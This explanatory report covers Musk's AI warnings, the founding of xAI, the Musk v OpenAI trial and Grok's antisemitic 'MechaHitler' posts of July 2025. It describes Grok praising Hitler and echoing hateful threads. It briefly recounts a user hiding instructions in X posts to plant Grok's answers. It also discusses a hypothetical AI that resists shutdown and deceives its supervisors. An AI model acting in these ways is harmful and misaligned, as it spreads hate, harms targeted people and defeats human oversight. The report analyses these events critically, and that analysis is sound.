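# The Guardian's coverage of Elon Musk, xAI and the Grok controversies

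## Musk's warnings about AI and the founding of xAI

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper, founded in 1821 as The Manchester Guardian and now owned by a trust set up to secure its editorial independence. It has covered Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, in its reporting on artificial intelligence since at least 2015. That year Musk helped found OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT and that he has since sued. He bought the social network Twitter in October 2022, later renaming it X, and founded the AI company xAI in March 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that shares its name with the models behind it. On X, the @grok account answers users in public. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October, but this report calls it xAI.

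This account of the coverage is based on bibliographic records, which give each article's author, date and headline. For the events themselves, it uses primary documents and other outlets. It does not draw on the text of The Guardian's articles, so it includes no judgment of how well the paper covered the events.

Grok and ChatGPT run on language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text until they can continue or answer text. Training adjusts a vast quantity of numbers inside the program. Nobody writes the tendencies and opinions in its output by hand, so they are hard to specify in advance and hard to remove afterwards. A quicker way to steer a chatbot is to change its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator supplies before a user's message. An operator can rewrite these in minutes, but doing so does not change the underlying model.

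Musk's warnings mostly concern existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who take the risk seriously tend to worry about control. A system far more capable than its makers, and with different aims, would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its aims afterwards. Others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, doubt that such machines would have any built-in drive to preserve themselves.

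### From the "demon" speech to the pause letter

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions from the audience at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was "probably" AI, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (2014). He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and compared AI's developers to the man in stories who wrongly trusts his pentagram and holy water to hold the demon. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, includes a sentence that shorter versions of the quotation omit, in which Musk said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the international level. Musk had been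 an early investor in the AI lab DeepMind, as Pastis (2023) noted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*.

Three months later Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Musk and Hawking both sat on its scientific advisory board. The signatories asked for research into keeping AI beneficial and under control, but did not ask anyone to stop building it. The Guardian reported the letter on the day of its release, 12 January 2015, in an article by Alex Hern headlined "Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'".

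OpenAI opened later that year as a nonprofit research lab. Musk invested early and co-chaired its board, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He resigned from the board in early 2018. OpenAI said he left to avoid a conflict of interest as Tesla's work on AI grew. In 2019, Musk added that Tesla and OpenAI had been competing for some of the same people and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". He did not specify what he disagreed with, and the two sides later fought over that question in court.

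Musk's public warnings continued while he sat on OpenAI's board. At a meeting of US state governors in 2017, he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and contrasted it with car accidents and faulty drugs, which harm individuals but not society as a whole. In two tweets Pastis collected from that year, Musk wrote in August that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea" and in September that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

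By 2020 Musk was complaining that he had "no control & only very limited insight" into OpenAI. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and within days he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was "scary good".

On 9 March 2023, Musk incorporated X.AI Corp., with himself as director and his adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to a Nevada business filing that Fortune described. Later that month he signed a second letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories cited risks including propaganda, lost jobs and society losing control of its machines, and worried that competing labs would skimp on safety. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru thought the letter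 sensationalist and said it distracted from harms AI was already doing.

The Guardian published at least two articles on this letter, according to bibliographic records. Alex Hern wrote "Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI 'digital minds'", dated 29 March 2023, and Kari Paul wrote "Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy", dated 1 April.

Strictly speaking, it was not inconsistent for Musk to found an AI company and sign the letter within weeks. The letter concerned the training of models stronger than GPT-4, and a firm with no model could have spent the six months hiring staff and buying chips without breaching its terms. But a pause at the frontier also helps those furthest behind, and by then Musk was among them. He therefore had something to gain from the pause besides safety, though this does not make his signature insincere.

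### TruthGPT and the announcement of xAI

Musk first explained his plan publicly in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, which aired on 17 April 2023. He said he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to work out what the universe is like. He said this might be "the best path to safety" because "an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans", who are an interesting part of it (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers of AI*). He also repeated that AI had the potential for "civilizational destruction", with a probability that was perhaps small but "not trivial", and again called for regulation.

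Musk also had a political complaint. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie", by which he meant making it politically correct, and he argued that the world needed a third option besides OpenAI and Google. He was thus offering truth as the remedy for two different problems, extinction and chatbots with left-wing opinions. A company could make real progress on the second without reducing the risk of the first.

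After the Carlson interview, Musk spoke of a "strong probability" that AI would bring an age of abundance and "some chance" that it would go wrong and destroy humanity, as quoted in The Hill's *Musk: There's a chance AI ‘goes wrong and destroys humanity’*. In May he told CNBC that he had been "a huge idiot" to leave OpenAI before it took off, and he worried that Microsoft, its largest backer, had more control over the company than its leaders realised.

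Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, when it had twelve people and no product. *Elon Musk launches xAI to rival OpenAI and Google*, an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, gave the company's stated goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" and named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as its adviser. That May, Hendrycks's organisation had published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

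Two days later Musk and his staff held a public audio discussion on Twitter. Musk said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and aimed to build "a good AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and perform the range of tasks that people can. Kyle Kosic, one of the founding engineers, argued that another competitor was good for safety because the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities". McBride and Metz (2023) note in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* that Musk had signed the pause letter less than six months before the launch.

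Musk said in the discussion that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He said he had been "somewhat reluctant to do anything in this space" because the power of a digital superintelligence concerned him. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a blog post that disputes his plan, gives the remarks at length and credits him with real concern about the problem.

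### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Musk argues, roughly, that powerful AI is coming and that some aim will govern what it does. If that aim is to understand the universe, the AI will, in his view, have a reason to preserve whatever is interesting. He considers a universe with people more interesting than one without, so he concludes that a maximally curious AI would leave people alone.

Honesty and curiosity are separate ideas. Honesty would protect people because if a system reported truthfully what it knew and what it was doing, its supervisors could find out about a problem by asking. Musk came close to this point in July 2023, when he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and gave as his example HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If developers reward a model for slanting its answers on one subject, it may come to slant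 them on others. This worry is reasonable whether or not an AI would find people interesting.

Curiosity doesn't make an AI honest, though. A detective who wants the truth may lie to suspects to get it. An AI that cared only about understanding the universe might see its human supervisors as an obstacle, because they could switch it off or take back its computers, and it would then have a motive to deceive them.

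Curiosity also does not lead to safety as directly as Musk proposed. People study many things that fascinate them by taking them apart. Even a very curious AI might be satisfied with observing a handful of humans, and its curiosity would then give it no reason to protect the other eight billion. Musk's comparison is also incomplete, because he weighed a universe with humanity against the same universe with nothing in humanity's place. A powerful AI would have other uses for the land, energy and matter that people need, including experiments, telescopes or beings of its own design that it found even more interesting. For curiosity to keep people safe, the AI would also have to prefer keeping them to using those resources in other ways.

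Another objection is that "truth-seeking" describes how an AI pursues its goals but leaves open what those goals are. According to the online essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, the most common reason to want truth is that true beliefs make for good predictions, which help with getting whatever one wants. The essay allows for exceptions, such as a child who reads about dinosaurs out of love for them. Musk presumably has in mind a similar interest in the universe for its own sake.

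The plan looks weakest at the step where somebody has to instil a love of truth in the AI. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about extinction risk from AI, says, "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI". Its example is Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The example is imperfect because a line about political incorrectness in a system prompt is very different from an attempt to train a deep love of truth, and its failure doesn't prove that the deeper attempt would fail. It does show that xAI asked for one kind of candour and got something else. According to the supplement, Musk tried to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt and complained that the problem was in the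 underlying model.

Musk said only that the idea "might" be the best path. It has some force as a reason to value honest AI. But it is a reason to expect a superintelligence to spare humanity only if the machine has exactly the right kind of curiosity and people are the best use of its resources. Musk's public remarks in 2023 gave little reason to count on either.

### A change of mind, or a wish for control?

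xAI grew quickly. It started life as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit, and dropped that status by May 2024. In March 2025 it took over X. SpaceX then acquired the combined business in February 2026, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and the last of Musk's eleven co-founders left the following month. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

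Musk repeated his fears about AI under oath in the OpenAI trial that spring. By August 2026 he was giving a starker reason for building it. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion. The news site The Information reported that at his first meeting with Cursor's staff, Musk called it inevitable that AI models would become impossible for humans to control. He argued that it was therefore imperative for SpaceX's AI division to build the technology before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That’s Literally Incomprehensible*, relayed the report with open hostility, asking why it matters who builds the technology first if nobody will be able to control it.

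One possible answer is that if control is bound to fail, the system's character at that point is what matters, and the first builder may get to choose it. This would fit with Musk's remarks in 2023, when he trusted in the machine's curiosity and said little about restraints. But Landymore found no coherent claim from Musk that his company would build AI more safely than its rivals, which is the most important part of this answer. The available account is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact reasoning.

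The dates do not fit well with the idea that Musk changed his mind, reluctantly joining the AI race after he had spent years asking for oversight, backed a pause and seen that no pause was coming. He had helped to found an AI lab about a year after the demon speech, so building AI in response to the danger was nothing new for him in 2023, and he incorporated xAI before the pause letter had a chance to fail. His own words in July 2023, however, do support the idea that he changed his mind.

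The other reading is that Musk wanted control over the technology all along. Carlson, a sympathetic interviewer, said on Fox that Musk had helped to fund OpenAI to "control it" and that Musk's position on the danger had never changed. Musk's complaints about OpenAI are often about who is in charge. In 2020 he complained that he lacked control over the company, and in 2023 that Microsoft had too much. In February 2025 xAI and other investors offered $97.4 billion to buy OpenAI.

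The second reading fits the sequence better, but it is easy to take too far. Someone who sincerely believed that AI could end civilisation, and who distrusted the others building it, would also warn the public, ask for regulation and try to get hold of the technology, so fear and ambition could have led Musk to do much the same things. The "huge idiot" remark suggests that he also felt ordinary business regret. It seems doubtful that he ever believed people like him should respond to the danger by staying out of AI.

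### The Guardian's own dealings with X and OpenAI

The Guardian has had its own dealings with companies on both sides of this story. On 13 November 2024 it stopped posting from its official accounts on X and explained the decision to readers in *Why the Guardian is no longer posting on X*. The editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, told staff that X was "a toxic media platform" whose owner had used its influence "to shape political discourse", according to Maher's *The Guardian departs ‘toxic media platform’ Twitter/X* (2024). She cited the "often disturbing content" on the site and the US presidential election campaign. Nieman Lab's *The Guardian won’t post on X anymore* (2024) reported that the paper left its old accounts in place, marked as archived, and that its reporters could still use X to gather news. The Irish Times' *Toxic X just not worth it anymore, the Guardian concludes* (2024) quoted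 Musk's reply that The Guardian was "irrelevant" and a "laboriously vile propaganda machine". Four months later X became part of xAI, so the same company now owned the platform The Guardian had left and the chatbot it was reporting on.

On 14 February 2025, The Guardian's parent company agreed a partnership with OpenAI, Musk's rival and by then his opponent in court. OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT would show users attributed summaries and extracts of Guardian journalism, and that the publisher would get OpenAI's software for its staff. The trade publication Press Gazette reported that The Guardian also receives payment for the use of its journalism.

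Readers of The Guardian's coverage of Musk, Grok or OpenAI should know about both interests. Neither interest is evidence that any article was slanted, and the three articles identified above, from 2015 and 2023, appeared before either decision.

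## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of turning a charity to private profit. The case raised the question of whether he feared AI or wanted to control it. OpenAI replied that he had tried to take over the company and was now trying to hold back a competitor. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

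### How the case came to trial

Musk filed his first complaint in a state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, accusing OpenAI and its executives of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of AI safety. He filed a new complaint in federal court on 5 August. He amended that complaint on 14 November to add two plaintiffs, according to a later order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). They were Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has children with Musk, and xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

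Musk also asked the court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case ran. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered him a fast trial. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the case would depend on whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a legal duty to use it for that purpose. If Musk had simply made a gift, he would have had much weaker grounds for complaint when OpenAI changed course.

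That April, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted a brief for twelve former OpenAI employees, who argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. The brief also included the charge that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI countersued the same month, alleging that Musk was using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit.

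In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public-benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit holds 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, but Gonzalez Rogers kept their decisions from the jury, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about them.

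In January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. The fraud claim had survived at that point, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026), but it did not reach the jury. The jury considered three claims, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust. He accused the same three, and OpenAI's for-profit company, of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft only of aiding the breach of trust.

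Musk wanted more than $180 billion, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and OpenAI's conversion reversed, according to Capital Brief. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him.

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Wazzan considered Musk's share of the early funding, his non-financial help, the stake the founders had tentatively planned for him in 2017 and his current stake in xAI. The xAI stake is an odd guide, since Musk's holding in a company he founded himself is little evidence of what he contributed to OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers allowed the evidence, noting that she could admit it without agreeing with the method.

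Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $38 million in OpenAI's first years. Others say $44 million, which one account dates to 2016 through 2020. Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, but when he left the board in February 2018 he promised to keep paying the nonprofit's rent. The most likely explanation is that the $38 million covers the direct donations and the $44 million also includes the rent and other later support. This is uncertain because The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* dates the whole $44 million to between 2015 and 2017.

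### A stolen charity or a failed takeover

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity," and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Musk's side argued that Altman and Brockman set up the for-profit within months of Musk's resignation. It said they then made deals with Microsoft worth $13 billion that stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources, while Brockman acquired a stake worth $30 billion (figures from Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

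Molo's most quotable exhibit was a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early days. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) recounts an entry in which Brockman called a plan to set up a for-profit company without Musk "morally bankrupt". The entry is awkward for Brockman, but it helps Musk less than it first appears to, because Brockman seems to have felt guilty about leaving Musk out rather than about starting a for-profit.

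OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI as long as he ran it. In early 2018 he proposed taking charge, either by owning most of a new for-profit subsidiary or by having Tesla absorb the whole organisation. His co-founders refused. Altman and Brockman testified that he then stopped funding the venture and left it to fail. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, recalled Musk telling them as he left that they had a "0 percent chance of success", according to The Ringer (2026).

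Sutskever also explained why the founders had wanted a for-profit. In 2017 OpenAI's system had done well at a Dota 2 video game tournament, and the team concluded that further progress would need far more computing power. A nonprofit funded by donations had no obvious way to pay for it.

Much of the testimony about the 2018 bid came from people Musk was suing, so it deserves some caution. But his own case supports it. Wazzan relied on the equity that the founders had proposed for Musk in 2017, and Musk himself told the jury that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. This is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to anyone profiting from OpenAI. He could still have been right about the law, since a donor who once hoped for shares may fairly complain if insiders later take a charity's assets for themselves. But the trial strengthened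 the view that control mattered to him at least as much as keeping OpenAI a nonprofit.

Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business, but she mostly refused, writing that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". By then, xAI had given up its own public-benefit status and was competing with OpenAI for the same customers. It was also suing OpenAI separately over trade secrets. Another judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, as the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. All this makes it easier to believe Altman's charge, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Musk wanted to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own company, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its promises.

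### What the jury could hear about AI risk

Musk testified from 28 to 30 April and repeated his frequent warning that AI could kill everyone. Gonzalez Rogers had already decided how much the trial would cover this risk. Musk had hired an AI safety expert, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell's four opinions were that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue it despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

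OpenAI tried to exclude all of Russell's testimony. The judge admitted his first three opinions, finding that the risks of AI were directly relevant to Musk's theory of the case. She excluded the fourth, in which Russell cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own, and an expert witness may not simply repeat what others have said. The judge also thought that such unsupported numbers would prejudice the jury more than inform it.

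Existential risk came up again on 30 April, when Molo asked what Russell could discuss on the stand and Gonzalez Rogers replied that the topic was outside the scope of the trial. Bibliographic records list a Guardian report from that day by Dara Kerr and Nick Robins-Early, with a headline that begins "Judge cuts off Musk's AI doomsday talk as his testimony ends".

The jury had to decide what OpenAI's founders had promised, whether they had broken the promise and when Musk found out. An extinction forecast would not have helped with any of these questions, so the judge's ruling should not be read as a view on whether the danger is real. The ruling also meant that a lawsuit Musk had framed around AI safety produced no finding about it, though Russell had not offered an opinion on OpenAI's particular safety practices anyway.

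Under cross-examination on 30 April, Musk was asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Musk called it a general practice among AI companies. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly", and added that it was standard to use other companies' models to validate one's own.

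The Ringer says Musk distilled OpenAI "code", which is not quite right, since distillation trains a model on another model's answers and does not require access to its code. The word "partly" also leaves open how much of Grok's training relied on OpenAI's models and which versions of Grok it affected. The admission fits poorly with Musk's case for founding xAI. In 2023 he said that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and promised a truth-seeking alternative. If he believed this, it was strange to use OpenAI's models to train Grok. Distillation also has a limited bearing on safety, because a model may copy some of another's cautious answers, but its developer still has to test whether that caution is reliable.

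### How the deadline decided the case

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, partly because memories fade. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, stressed this point in his closing argument. By his team's count, witnesses had claimed 150 to 200 times not to remember something, and nearly all of those claims came from Musk's side.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. (The Ringer reverses the two periods, but the Daily Journal also gives three years for the charitable trust claim.) He filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so the three-year cut-off was 5 August 2021. For Microsoft, it was November 2021, three years before Musk amended his complaint. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports the same months, August and November 2021, from the verdict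 form. Musk had sued in time if he learned of the alleged breach after the cut-off.

The two-year limit on unjust enrichment seems to imply a cut-off in August 2022, but MLex gives August 2021 for every claim except the one against Microsoft. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because if Musk knew the relevant facts before August 2021, he was too late under either date.

Musk told the jury that he had come to understand what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His lawyers pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which led OpenAI to remove the limits it had placed on investors' profits. This was his best argument, because someone could have known for years about a for-profit arm with capped returns, set up to fund a nonprofit, without knowing that the caps would be removed. He was not entirely consistent about the date. He had told the court earlier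 that he reached his conclusion and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023, but either year would have been recent enough.

OpenAI answered that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Its lawyers also had term sheets and Musk's old emails and tweets, which suggested that he had held much the same grievance for years. Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to throw the case out on this ground before trial and left the disputed facts to the jury.

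The verdict form had eight questions. The jurors answered yes to the first and third, finding that the deadline barred both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. Under the form's instructions, they then skipped the remaining questions. The claim against Microsoft for aiding a breach also failed, because it depended on the claim over the breach itself. The nine jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours.

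The jury was advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, made the final decision and could have departed from the verdict. She adopted it immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", Fortune (2026) reported.

### What remains undecided

Both sides claimed more than the jury found. Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", and that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the breach, which matters for his credibility, but nobody asked them why he waited. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and wrote on X that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, though the jury made no such finding.

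So it remains unsettled whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and, if they did, whether Altman and Brockman breached it. The jurors also skipped two of OpenAI's other defences, that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants and that his own misconduct should bar him from winning. OpenAI's countersuit was not on the verdict form.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date on which he learned something is a question of fact. The jury was advisory, however, and Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that such a jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal would therefore depend on the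 judge's decision to accept the jury's finding. This probably helps Musk only a little, because appeals courts also defer to trial judges on the facts. No ruling seems to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

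## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler and began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the Wolfenstein video games. xAI halted the posts the same day and apologised later that week. Musk, xAI and outside experts gave different explanations, none of which covers everything that happened.

### From Musk's complaint to xAI's apology

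In June, when asked about political violence, Grok said that right-wing attacks had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing ones since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, although the answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use to train the chatbot. According to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), the replies included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

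Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". xAI also added new instructions to Grok's published system prompt, most likely on Sunday 6 July, though some accounts say 4 or 7 July. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". The Decoder reported that when The New York Times tested Grok again on political violence, the chatbot now associated the left with more incidents. By 6 July Grok was also posting about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood, and Gizmodo ran an article that day under the headline "Elon Musk's 'Upgraded' AI Is Spewing Antisemitic Propaganda".

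A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". In replies on 8 July, Grok treated the account as genuine, attached the name to a woman in an unrelated video, and used a far-right catchphrase about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it described camps as an effective answer. Neo-Nazi accounts prompted similar posts, and other users got Grok to write rape fantasies about a policy researcher in Minnesota.

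At about 7 p.m. in New York, the @grok account posted that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts". xAI also took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the prompt. It limited the account to generating images and then stopped that too, though people could still use Grok in private chats, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

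X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her departure the next morning. She did not mention Grok, and Ha (2025) noted in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* that her exit had reportedly been months in the making. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July as planned. On the night of 11 to 12 July, it apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced".

### How the @grok account produces a reply

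When a user tags @grok in a post, xAI's software collects that post and the thread around it, and may add other posts or web pages that it finds by searching. It sends this material to the language model as text, along with xAI's own instructions. The model generates a reply, often under 450 characters long, and the software publishes it on X. The reply becomes part of the thread, so it can influence the next reply.

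Strangers therefore write much of the model's input. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for such a system. In February 2025 he described how a user had hidden instructions in posts on X so that Grok would give a planted answer to anyone whose question contained a certain keyword.

A company can also check a model's replies before publishing them. xAI announced on 8 July that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Any check it had before then evidently failed to stop Grok from praising Hitler.

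### What caused the posts

The line in Grok's published prompt about politically incorrect claims was an obvious possible cause, since xAI had added it days earlier and removed it during the crisis. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that Grok's apparent shift to the right came after xAI changed the prompt. Willison also at first suspected this line, along with the one about media bias.

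However, *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025) points out that the line asked for well-substantiated claims and does not appear to direct Grok to produce hate speech. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A model might react strongly to the words "politically incorrect" and barely at all to the requirement that claims be well substantiated. This would explain the weekend's change in tone, but not the sudden jump two days later.

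The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 questions, and its results also suggest that the published prompts had a milder effect. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

xAI itself evidently did not think the line too dangerous to use. According to the Times's chronology, it put the line back on 15 July, and no outbreak on the scale of 8 July seems to have followed. This isn't a clean test, because xAI had changed the model and other instructions in the meantime. The record for that day is also confusing. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI seemed to have removed the permission on 15 July. Both accounts could be right, since xAI publishes separate prompts for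 its chat assistant and for the @grok bot. The permission had never fully gone away in any case. Grok 4's prompt still contained it after xAI had deleted it for Grok 3, as The Decoder (2025) found.

On 9 July Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Many users did try to provoke it, much as people on Twitter had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release in 2016. But some of the Nazi references in July 2025 came without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and the historian Angus Johnston called the claim that Grok had been manipulated "easily falsified". The user who asked for a 20th-century figure was plainly seeking a provocative answer, but Grok supplied the name. Musk's explanation also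 does not account for why Grok had become so compliant that week.

xAI's apology gave an answer to that. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company wrote, it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that xAI had retired. These told Grok to "tell it like it is", to have no fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI found that the instructions led Grok to repeat the views already in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have declined to answer.

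xAI based this conclusion on "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault disappears. This is much better evidence than a guess based on timing, but xAI did not publish the results.

The apology fits the events of 8 July well. The update ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. in New York), roughly when the account stopped replying in text. The apology also explains why the replies took on the character of the threads they appeared in. But xAI's staff noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", so the update stayed live for at least about three hours after they knew something was wrong.

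But the code change cannot have caused the posts about Jewish executives, because Gizmodo had reported them the day before the change. xAI also did not explain who had written the retired instructions or whether they had caused similar trouble when first used. It had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Willison found that the sentence about offending politically correct people did not appear anywhere in the history of those published prompts, so anyone who relied on the public file in July would have missed the instructions that xAI later blamed.

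xAI stressed that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model". Outside experts mostly looked at the model. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told CNN that a model has to have been trained on conspiracy theories to talk about them, and mentioned forums like 4chan as a possible source. Training data explains how Grok could produce antisemitic tropes so fluently when no instruction spelled them out. But it does not explain the timing. As Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* observed, it wouldn't account for such a change after a single update.

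It could do so if xAI had also retrained the model. Foulds and colleagues raised this possibility because Musk had talked of using Grok to rewrite its own training data. Experts who spoke to The American Prospect (2025) thought Musk was almost certainly changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model on human feedback, or both. The magazine added that such changes are hard to manage because of how concepts are linked inside a model. Contempt for political correctness often appears alongside open bigotry online, so training a model to express that contempt might well make it somewhat bigoted too. However, there is no public evidence that xAI retrained Grok that week, and the company's apology implies that the model was not the cause.

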